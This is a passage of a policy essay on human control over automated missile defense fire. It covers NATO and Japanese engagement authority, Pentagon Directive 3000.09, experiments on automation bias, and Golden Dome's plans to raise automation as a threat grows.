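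### What each design gains and loses

NATO's and Japan's designs are about equally fast when the country under attack is the one that consented. NATO's is much faster when the target is another country, because its members agreed years ago to treat an attack on one as a matter for all, while Japan's law requires ministers to judge the particular attack. For a government wary of joining another country's war by accident, that delay is the purpose of the law, but it may lead to the loss of an ally's base.

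Responsibility is clearer in Japan than in NATO. A minister signs the order, the prime minister approves either the order or the procedures behind it, and the Diet is told the result. If a NATO interceptor launched from Romania hit the wrong target, the Council could blame the commander, the commander could blame the American crew, and Romania could cite the treaty. Großwald observes that under the new Baltic mission, the alliance's military command would now be responsible for a misidentification over Vilnius. That establishes who made the mistake, but Lithuanian voters have no power to remove a NATO general.

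Japan may not carry out an Article 82-3 intercept over another country. This limit doesn't fully control where debris lands, but most would fall in the sea or on Japan, whose government accepted the risk. NATO can't rely on a similar limit because it defends a crowded continent. Its members can consent to debris on one another's territory, and arguably did so when they agreed to defend all of it, but they can't consent for neutral countries such as Austria. The Council could at least decide in advance how much risk to a neutral country is acceptable when a missile is heading for an empty field, and who pays for the damage. If it has done so, it hasn't announced the decision publicly.

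## Can a supervising operator really control the system

NATO and Japan decide in advance who may fire, so during an attack they depend on the crew to notice when a particular shot would be a mistake. American policy also relies on operators. It allows software to choose and attack targets if people can exercise judgment over the process, and it is least restrictive about defensive weapons that an operator can stop. Most of the evidence suggests that operators cannot be relied on to catch errors in time.

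### What Pentagon policy requires

The U.S. Department of Defense first issued its rules on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised them in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The revised directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

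Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Patriot in automatic mode fits this description, at least in principle.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. An Aegis ship with a rule to fire at anything low, fast and inbound is therefore an autonomous weapon, whereas GMD is semi-autonomous when its crew starts a sequence against one particular missile.

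The directive also treats interceptors that find their own target after launch as semi-autonomous only if the crew's procedures maximize the likelihood that the seeker will detect only targets the operator selected. In April 2003, a Patriot interceptor's seeker found a Navy jet that nobody had selected. The directive now also requires screens that show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. Such a screen could have helped the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" that day.

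The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment rather than people, when they are used for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on staffed installations or crewed platforms such as ships.

### Does the exemption cover a city or a country?

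The wording suits a ship or an air base. It is harder to apply to the wider areas that missile defenses protect.

| Automatic fire by | In defense of | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | An air base | Yes |
| An Aegis ship | Itself | Yes |
| A launcher on an IBCS network | A base some distance away | Probably, because the text includes networked defense from another location |
| Patriot or THAAD | A city | Doubtful, unless the city contains a base that is also under attack |
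| An Aegis ship with SM-3s | An ally several hundred kilometers away | Hard to argue, because the ship is not defending itself and the defense is not local |
| GMD | The United States | No, on any ordinary reading of "local" |

A weapon outside the exemption is still legal, but it needs the senior review, which the deputy secretary of defense can waive in urgent cases. GMD, as the Army describes it, probably does not need the review, because the directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. GMD would lose that second exemption if an upgrade let the software start sequences against missiles that appeared after the release.

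The Pentagon has not made public how it reads these clauses. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes how even an Army colonel working on defenses against drones thought the policy forbade uses of autonomy that it expressly exempts.

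### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was September 3, so a newer version may already have replaced the wording above. Under the memorandum, systems should be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. This standard is more useful than "appropriate judgment" because testers could measure it.

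DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire, and that an enemy might provoke such accidents to get American forces expelled from a host country.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require a way to end an engagement, a fail-safe that restores manual control, records of how the system selected its targets, and a central file of failures and near misses. The central file would be especially valuable in missile defense, where the public has no count of the false tracks that crews have caught. But NOTUS's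 *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text does not explain what human judgment would look like. The bill would give DOT&E much of the testing work in a year when the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. That might cover the software staffs use to prepare defended areas and firing doctrine. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that links sensors to shooters as a weapon system in its own right. IBCS would clearly meet that definition, and C2BMC might, although it does not launch anything.

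### The UN talks and nuclear weapons

A growing number of governments and campaign groups want international rules on autonomous weapons or a ban on them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Government experts hold the main talks under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, and their mandate called for the elements of an agreement by the end of 2026. Their draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. That description would include Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes.

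Few participants in the talks on autonomous weapons want to ban missile defenses. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose 2021 proposal has strongly influenced the talks, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. It would regulate the rest by requiring human supervision and limiting their targets, where and how long they operate, and their use near civilians. A ship's defense against incoming missiles easily meets most of these conditions, but a Patriot battery beside a busy air corridor would have more trouble meeting them. The United States has generally preferred existing law and voluntary standards to a new treaty.

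American commitments on human control of nuclear weapons are firmer, but they don't cover today's GMD, Aegis, THAAD and Patriot interceptors, which carry no nuclear warheads. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control that decision. The Senate draft would forbid using autonomy or AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. These rules would have applied to Safeguard, whose interceptors had nuclear warheads.

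The word "informing" makes the promise of human involvement overlap slightly with missile defense, because some of the satellites and radars that supply data to Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) also warn the president of a nuclear attack. The promise covers the use of their data to decide whether to retaliate, but not the use of the same data, a minute earlier, to decide whether to intercept.

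### What Army psychologists found after 2003

The year after Patriot shot down two friendly jets, the general in charge of Army air defense training asked how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and a small team spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading the inquiry files, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

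*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), written for the Army, summarizes older research showing that even highly motivated people find it hard to watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can fill in a log without thinking about what the entries mean. A Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) shift lasts 12 hours, and although the crew spends much of it on simulations, nobody can stay fully alert throughout.

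Operators also lose situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is there, understand it and anticipate what will happen next. A Patriot operator might see a fast track and understand that the software has classified it as a missile, yet fail to anticipate that the battery is about to fire. Someone who has been watching rather than acting takes longer to notice a problem and longer still to work out what to do.

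The rest of the answer was specific to the Army. Its Patriot units had a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", in Hawley's words. They practiced air battles as a routine to master, much as they practiced setting up the equipment. Crews who performed the routine well believed they were ready for combat, although they had rarely had to decide whether the software was wrong. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion positions. In 2017 Hawley wrote that soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient.

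This case study of two accidents explains them convincingly, but it can't measure how much each cause contributed. Crews with the same habits also correctly engaged nine missiles in the same war. Army testing could have supplied more of the missing evidence. In the 2006 test of new Patriot software, according to Hawley, the testers treated the operators' effect on performance as secondary and as something questionnaires could mostly settle.

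### Experiments on automation bias

Controlled experiments can isolate the machine's effect. Automation bias is the habit of accepting what a machine reports instead of checking it. People with this bias miss problems that the machine fails to flag (errors of omission) and follow its advice even when better evidence contradicts it (errors of commission).

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that monitored the gauges. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it caught the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although they knew that the gauges were fully reliable and the aid was not. The task resembled an air defense operator's, with several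 things to watch and a machine that was nearly always right. The students had far less training than a Patriot crew and nothing at stake. But in a related simulator study, 25 airline pilots missed about 55 percent of the automation failures, so professional experience alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes two experiments in which 558 people saw a rapid series of images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance. The participants were not soldiers, and the images were hard to remember, which made any advice attractive. But a missile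 defense operator is in a somewhat similar position, with no independent view of the target.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also from 2024, reports an online survey in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those who knew the least were slightly averse to it, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. The survey couldn't reproduce the pressure of a control van, but the pattern is worrying for an army that trains its operators in short courses.

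The best recent evidence on trained professionals comes from medicine. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from a language model on six written cases. For half the doctors, three of the six answers contained deliberate mistakes. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the others, although all the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI critically. The sample was small, but the result is more troubling for missile defense because a Patriot crew has much less time than these doctors had, and less evidence to check the advice against.

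None of these experiments tested a qualified missile crew facing a false track with seconds left to act. The effect ran in the same direction in all of them, but the percentages can't be assumed to apply to real crews. Soldiers know their equipment better than the volunteers did, but they also encounter errors much less often, which usually makes errors harder to spot.

### When supervision amounts to full automation

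American air defense systems have long had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined this requirement, and that in practice officials accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting it. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

A simple formula shows what he means:

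**Chance of a useful veto = A × R × T**

To stop a mistaken engagement, an operator must be paying attention when the error appears, recognize it, and be able to act in time. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the operator is paying attention, a 30 percent chance that an attentive operator recognizes the error, and a 50 percent chance that an operator who has recognized it can stop the engagement in time. The operator then stops 12 percent of mistaken engagements. Poor training lowers the chance of recognizing the error, and if that chance is close to zero, the crew's attention and speed hardly matter.

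The argument is sound for catching errors but too strong when applied to everything a crew does. Even a badly trained crew can follow an order to hold fire, change modes or protect an air corridor, and software without a crew could not take those orders from a headquarters by voice. Hawley also admits that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising such a system. Without a standard, neither the Army nor its critics can show whether its crews are trained well enough to really supervise the system.

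### Do the usual defenses of automatic fire hold up?

Supporters of automatic fire in missile defense argue that interceptors strike objects, not people, and the directive's exemption reflects this view. The argument is strong for GMD, THAAD and the SM-3, where mistakes mostly waste interceptors, create debris and cause diplomatic trouble. It is much weaker for Patriot, which can hit crewed aircraft. In 2003, Patriot killed three airmen after its software labeled their aircraft as missiles.

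They also argue that a ballistic missile is easier to recognize than an aircraft, which is largely true when radars can track it for several minutes. Few false tracks would follow a path set by gravity from one radar's view into another's. However, a Patriot battery may have only seconds of data, and the shot that destroyed the Navy jet in 2003 began when software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. A missile's path also doesn't reveal intent, so it doesn't help an official distinguish an attack from a satellite launch in the first few minutes.

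The most serious defense of limiting the operator's control is that hesitation can let a missile destroy a city. An operator who can stop mistaken shots can also stop correct ones. In the earlier hypothetical campaign, the software labeled 22 tracks as missiles, and two of them were friendly aircraft. Suppose each aircraft carries two people, each missile would kill five, and every interceptor would hit. An operator who stops half the mistaken shots saves two lives. The veto then saves more lives than it loses only if the operator wrongly stops fewer than 2 percent of the shots at real missiles. If one of the 20 missiles carries a nuclear warhead that would kill 100,000 people, the limit falls to about one in 50,000, and no crew could demonstrate such reliability.

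When a nuclear attack is plausible and only seconds remain, a strong bias toward firing makes sense. The case is weaker when there are minutes to spare. A GMD official who spends one of seven minutes on a doubtful track may lose nothing, while a mistaken release could use four of the country's 44 interceptors just before a real attack. The danger of hesitating is a reason to accept the software's errors in some situations, but it doesn't make the supervisor better at catching them.

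### What might help

Each of the main remedies mostly improves one part of the formula.

| Remedy | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training and longer assignments | Recognizing the error | General warnings about automation do little |
| More points of intervention | Time to act | Each pause uses up part of the engagement window |
| Staged automation | Attention | More modes for a crew to confuse |
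| A second sensor | Recognizing the error | Both sensors may feed the same faulty software |
| Abort after launch | Time to act | Only seconds remain, and someone must notice unprompted |

The Defense Science Board recommended training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", and Hawley likewise wants crews to practice on tough cases until they learn when to trust the software. Such practice is better than lectures. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Two people working together also made as many of both errors as one person alone, so the second console in a Patriot van may not be much of a safeguard. Longer assignments would let soldiers gain experience, but the Army would have to change how it moves people between jobs.

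When commanders put Patriot's launchers on standby in 2003, they added a point at which operators could intervene, but this safeguard failed. A pause helps if the operator learns something during it, such as whether another radar has the track, and if the screen shows clearly what will happen when the pause ends. Otherwise, the crew approves the same classification a few seconds later.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan described ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is roughly level five, at which the computer acts if a person approves, and its automatic mode is level six, at which the person has a limited time to object. A finer scheme could let the system fire automatically at well-confirmed missiles but require approval for the rest. The system could also hand tasks back to people from time to time. Hawley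 and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people caught more of the automation's failures after taking over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes. A missile defense crew could do the same in simulation. Moving tasks between the crew and the computer during a raid would be dangerous, as the confusion over Patriot's modes showed.

Checking against a second sensor depends least on an operator's alertness, because the software can make the comparison and warn the crew when only one radar reports a missile. The experiments suggest that people do much better when prompted than when they have to notice an error themselves.

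Patriot and Aegis crews should keep the ability to destroy an interceptor in flight, but the loss of the Navy jet in 2003 showed how little time they may have to use it. When a unit fires on remote data, an alarm could at least alert the crew if the unit's own radar then finds no target at the expected position.

For Patriot, the second sensor and a clear warning before launch look most promising, because crews have so little time to use their skill. For GMD and Aegis, where crews have minutes, training in judgment should help more.

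The Army could test whether crews can really control the system, at modest cost, by extending the unannounced trials suggested for GMD to every kind of crew and also counting the real missiles that each crew wrongly lets through. If a crew caught 29 false tracks in a row, the Army could be 95 percent confident that it catches at least nine in ten. The false tracks would have to be rare, or the crew would learn to expect them. At one false track for every 20 missiles, a trial with 29 false tracks would require 580 simulated missiles, which is a lot for one exercise but manageable for a crew that trains on simulations every shift.

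## Golden Dome and automation that rises with the threat

A trial like that tests a crew in one mode, but the managers of Golden Dome want a system that changes modes as an attack develops. President Trump ordered the program in January 2025 to defend the whole United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles and large drones. The system would connect existing weapons with new ones, perhaps including interceptors in orbit, and the Pentagon wants a first version by the summer of 2028.

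At a conference on September 14, 2026, General Michael Guetlein, the director of Golden Dome, said that its command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" during peacetime and can shift toward "more and more automation" when the threat accelerates. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes these remarks and likens the arrangement to a slider. The word "can" describes what the equipment will allow, not a setting that anyone has ordered.

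### What the command software is for

Guetlein calls the software a "glue layer", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors* (2026). Each weapon already has its own command system, and the new layer would let those systems exchange data directly. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2026, Guetlein said that weapons sent overseas must be able to fight alone, but the Pentagon can network and automate weapons based at home. AI would then interpret more data and produce a better fire control solution.

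C2BMC already merges sensor data but doesn't fire weapons, and Golden Dome's software may do both. Guetlein said in *Defending the Homeland* (2025), a Reagan Foundation panel discussion, that a team of companies was working on fire control software as well as command and control. It isn't public whether the new software will send launch orders itself or only pass recommendations to existing fire control systems. If it sends the orders, one wrong setting could affect the weapons of several services at once.

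The companies form a consortium that began work in July 2025. It had six members in January 2026 and 11 in April. *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (Easley, 2026) reported nine in August. Guetlein planned to have a basic command system by summer 2026 and to connect interceptors to it in 2027.

The program has held two large tests. In the first, in fall 2025, an interceptor hit its target, and Guetlein told reporters that the result showed the approach to command and control was right, according to Defense Daily. The second was presumably the June 2026 test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Easley reports that Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the program's vice director, said the tests were meant to validate software and links between sensors and weapons that may differ from today's. Neither general said who approved the shots or whether the software changed its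 level of automation. As with the earlier tests of remote engagement, a hit provides little information about how the software handles a doubtful track or whether a crew could take back control during a raid.

### Advice from AI and permission to fire

A missile defense system can use more AI without firing more automatically. Very advanced software could merge tracks, pick out warheads and rank possible shots, yet still wait for a person to approve every launch. An Aegis ship in Auto-Special mode, by contrast, uses a few if-then rules to fire on its own.

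Most public statements about Golden Dome concern AI that advises. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in command and control. Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) reports that the Army planned to first list everything people do at IBCS terminals and launching stations, then define the data behind each task. This is a sensible start, because the tasks carry very different risks. If software miscounts the remaining interceptors, a crew can correct the error, but wrongly labeling an airliner as hostile could get people killed.

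The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" can obscure whether a person must approve each intercept. Defense One (2025) quotes a contractor who wants to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and reduce the number needed from a dozen to two. The contractor's software, as described, recommends intercepts. If a person has to accept each recommendation, that person is still in the loop, but with fewer colleagues to notice a mistake.

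Kathy Warden, the head of Northrop Grumman, said on the Reagan Foundation panel that AI in fire control needs different governance from AI that flies an aircraft. She didn't say what the rules should be. Even purely advisory AI needs rules, because a wrong track or a badly ranked list affects the result whether a person or a program makes the final decision.

### How a change of level could work

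The Pentagon hasn't published its levels of automation. A simple scheme might have four:

1. A person approves each shot.
2. A person approves a group of tracks, and software times the launches, much as in GMD.
3. Software fires at tracks that meet preset criteria after a short delay, during which a person can object.
4. Software fires at such tracks immediately.

The level could vary across the country. A commander could leave GMD at level 2 while a battery facing a swarm of cruise missiles went to level 3.

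Something must also prompt the change, and each possible trigger has a weakness.

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A commander's order during a crisis | A person can weigh the political situation | It may come too late in a surprise attack |
| Intelligence that an enemy is preparing missiles | It may come hours ahead | The enemy can stage or hide preparations |
| The number of tracks | Software can count them at once | The enemy can add cheap rockets or false tracks |
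| The time left for each decision | It reflects what a crew can actually do | Boost-phase weapons would nearly always be automatic |
| Loss of contact with headquarters | The defense keeps working | Jamming or a simple fault could cause it |

The trigger could be the number of tracks. The official in the earlier GMD example had 450 seconds, enough to handle 15 tracks if each decision took 30 seconds, so planners might have the system switch to level 3 at the sixteenth. An enemy who knew this could fire one real missile and 15 cheap rockets to make the defense automatic, perhaps hoping that it would waste interceptors. The enemy could also keep the total to 15 tracks if it preferred to face a slow, overworked official.

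Whoever can change the automation level holds a large part of the authority to fire. A commander who raises it permits software to launch many interceptors. If software raises it under a preset rule, the human decision was the approval of that rule, possibly years earlier. A cautious design would let software recommend a higher level but require a named officer to order it. That works for midcourse defense, where there are minutes to decide, but not for a boost-phase shot.

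Returning to a lower level of automation poses several problems. If the system became automatic at 16 tracks and manual again at 15, it could switch back and forth as radars gained and lost objects. A lower threshold for the return, such as eight tracks, would prevent this. The crew would also need a moment to learn what the software had already fired at. Interceptors in flight would continue toward their targets unless designers had included a way to abort them.

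Every automatic permission should also expire unless someone renews it. Expiry would matter most if communications failed, when a weapon could hold its fire, keep its last setting or become automatic. Holding fire would reward an enemy for jamming the link, while becoming automatic could let the weapon fire without human approval just because an antenna broke. Guetlein told senators that some parts of Golden Dome will be able to work independently when disconnected from the network, but he didn't say what they may shoot at.

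Permission to fire that expires ten minutes after the last contact would be a reasonable compromise. An enemy would have to jam the link for ten minutes before attacking, and the jamming would warn the defenders. For an interceptor in low orbit, the permission would also have to specify a place, because the interceptor travels more than 4,000 kilometers over the ground in ten minutes. One permitted to fire over North Korea could soon be over another country and still be permitted to fire.

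### An ambiguous launch

Suppose North Korea launches a large liquid-fuel rocket during a quiet week that could be carrying a satellite or a warhead. Golden Dome is at level 1 and has interceptors in orbit. The detection, firing solution and burnout times below come from the American Physical Society's estimates for the Hwasong-15, and the human delays are assumptions.

| Seconds after launch | Event |
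|---|---|
| 45 | Sensors confidently detect the rocket |
| 65 | Software has a firing solution; interceptors must leave now if the constellation allows no decision time |
| 75 | The alert reaches an official |
| 95 | The official finishes checking whether North Korea announced a satellite launch; interceptors must leave now if the constellation allows 30 seconds |
| 105 | The official's order reaches the interceptors |
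| 289 | The engines burn out |

The order arrives 40 seconds late for the smaller constellation and ten seconds late for the larger one. Level 3 would help only a little. With the larger constellation, the official would have ten seconds to object, because an objection also takes ten seconds to arrive. With the smaller one, the interceptors would already have left.

Even a rocket clearly heading for orbit may be dangerous. Guillot, the head of Northern Command, warns that China and Russia are developing missiles that could send a warhead partway around the Earth in orbit before bringing it down.

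If boost-phase interceptors in orbit hold fire, midcourse interceptors still get a chance to stop the warhead. Suppose the midcourse interceptors succeed 91 percent of the time and the orbiting ones would succeed 70 percent of the time. Holding fire in the boost phase then raises the chance that the warhead gets through from 2.7 percent to 9 percent. If one such launch in 100 were an attack whose warhead would kill 100,000 people if it got through, firing early would save 63 lives per launch on average. But firing early would kill as many people as it saved if each shot at a harmless rocket had a one in 1,600 chance of starting a war that killed 100,000.

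In quiet times, the chance that a launch is an attack is probably much lower than one in 100. North Korea made more than a dozen ICBM test flights between 2022 and 2024, according to Guillot, and none was an attack. If the chance is one in 1,000, a one in 16,000 risk of war is enough to make holding fire the better choice. In a severe crisis, when half of such launches might be attacks, firing early would be worthwhile unless the risk of war exceeded about one in 16. The probabilities are invented, but they support Guetlein's basic idea that the right level of automation depends on how likely an attack is.

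Golden Dome's first priority is defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to remarks by Guetlein reported in Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. This is a problem for a system whose automation rises with the threat, because the strike would come while automation was at its peacetime level and might kill the people who were supposed to raise it. Against this threat, the peacetime setting and the line of succession matter more than how automatic the system can become.

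### The arguments over speed, rules and triggers

Program officials defend automation on grounds of speed and scale. Guetlein told senators that China has from several hundred to tens of thousands of each type of attack weapon, including missiles and drones. If 1,000 missiles arrived together, an official with 450 seconds would have less than half a second for each. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, goes further than Guetlein and argues that the command system must be fully autonomous (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

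Scale is a convincing argument for automation against a huge raid, but a weak one for the version of Golden Dome due in 2028. A rogue state would probably fire far fewer missiles, and ten ICBMs would leave an official 45 seconds for each. Speed is a better argument, especially against missiles fired from a submarine near the coast, and it is strongest for boost-phase interceptors. But the Pentagon may never buy those interceptors. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) reports that Guetlein now treats them as optional and dependent on whether they are affordable.

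Gopalaswamy and Dant support the program, including its interceptors in orbit, and agree that no human chain of command could act on thousands of tracks in time. They object that nobody has explained who decides that the threat has accelerated, or which engagements the software must reject. They found sensors, interceptors and launches in the public contract awards, but no rule connecting sensor to shooter and no test of one. Such rules may exist in classified documents, but companies can't build software around a rule they haven't received, and Gopalaswamy and Dant report that industry is waiting for one.

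They point out that unclear authority can also cause a failure to act. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia for 17 nights in a row. The base detected them but couldn't establish their intent, and nobody had the authority to stop them. The next month, an attack drone approached an American outpost in Jordan as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack killed three American soldiers. An automatic rule might have saved them, though a crude one could have shot down the friendly drone instead.

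One proposed model is Israel's Home Front Command, whose system can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection without a human decision. Officials wrote its rules in advance and have tested them against thousands of real launches. The comparison is useful but limited, because a false alarm sends people to shelters for a few minutes, while a false interception could start a war. The rules for firing must therefore require much stronger evidence. The United States also has no comparable record of attacks on its own territory to learn from.

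Gopalaswamy and Dant also ask what happens if an adversary learns what raises or lowers the level of automation. Officials haven't answered this directly, though Guetlein defends the program's general secrecy as protection against adversaries. Secret triggers would be harder to exploit, but an enemy could still fire a few rockets and watch how the defense reacts. A country planning a harmless test also wouldn't know what to avoid if the triggers were secret. Requiring two independent signs of an attack, such as many launches plus an intelligence warning, would make the trigger harder to fake.

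Under Guetlein's peacetime setting, a person would have to approve each shot, which partly addresses the fear that interceptors might fire on a satellite launch or missile test. This protection is weakest in a crisis, when the United States would raise its level of automation while other countries kept launching satellites. Planners could exempt announced launches from automatic fire, but an enemy might then disguise an attack as an announced satellite launch. Exempting only announced launches from countries outside the conflict would avoid most of that risk.

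### Who would order a shot from orbit

The space-based interceptors are still prototypes. Twelve contractors passed the first round of ground tests in August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027, according to Arms Control Today. The government has not said publicly who would hold engagement authority for them.

Northern Command has the best claim to engagement authority over Golden Dome. It is the program's "supported" command and already controls the release of GMD's interceptors. In January 2026 it created Joint Task Force-Gold under Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who also leads the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command (U.S. Northern Command, 2026). Guillot calls the task force the "operational arm" of Northern Command's air and missile defenses. This suggests that the task force would run Golden Dome from day to day, but doesn't establish who could order an interceptor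 to fire.

Space Command is another candidate. Its head, General Stephen Whiting, wants Golden Dome's new capabilities to "nest right into our overall command-and-control system", according to Aerospace America. Northern, Space and Strategic Commands sit on a council that advises Guetlein, and could settle the matter there. Other commands will also have an interest. Guetlein said on the Reagan Foundation panel that interceptors in orbit would pass over every combatant command and support them all. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* (2026) reports that the command software could spread to American forces overseas.

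The commander of the threatened region usually leads the defense, but that rule won't work in the boost phase because the target isn't yet clear. Sixty-five seconds after a North Korean launch, the rocket could be heading for Guam, Alaska or orbit. Authority would have to depend on something known earlier, such as the launch site, or belong to one commander for the whole constellation. If software could fire without that commander's approval, the interceptors would probably need the Pentagon's senior review for autonomous weapons, because defending a country from orbit is hard to call "local defense", which can be exempt. The president could keep the decision to arm the interceptors, as with Safeguard, but would have to make it before the launch.
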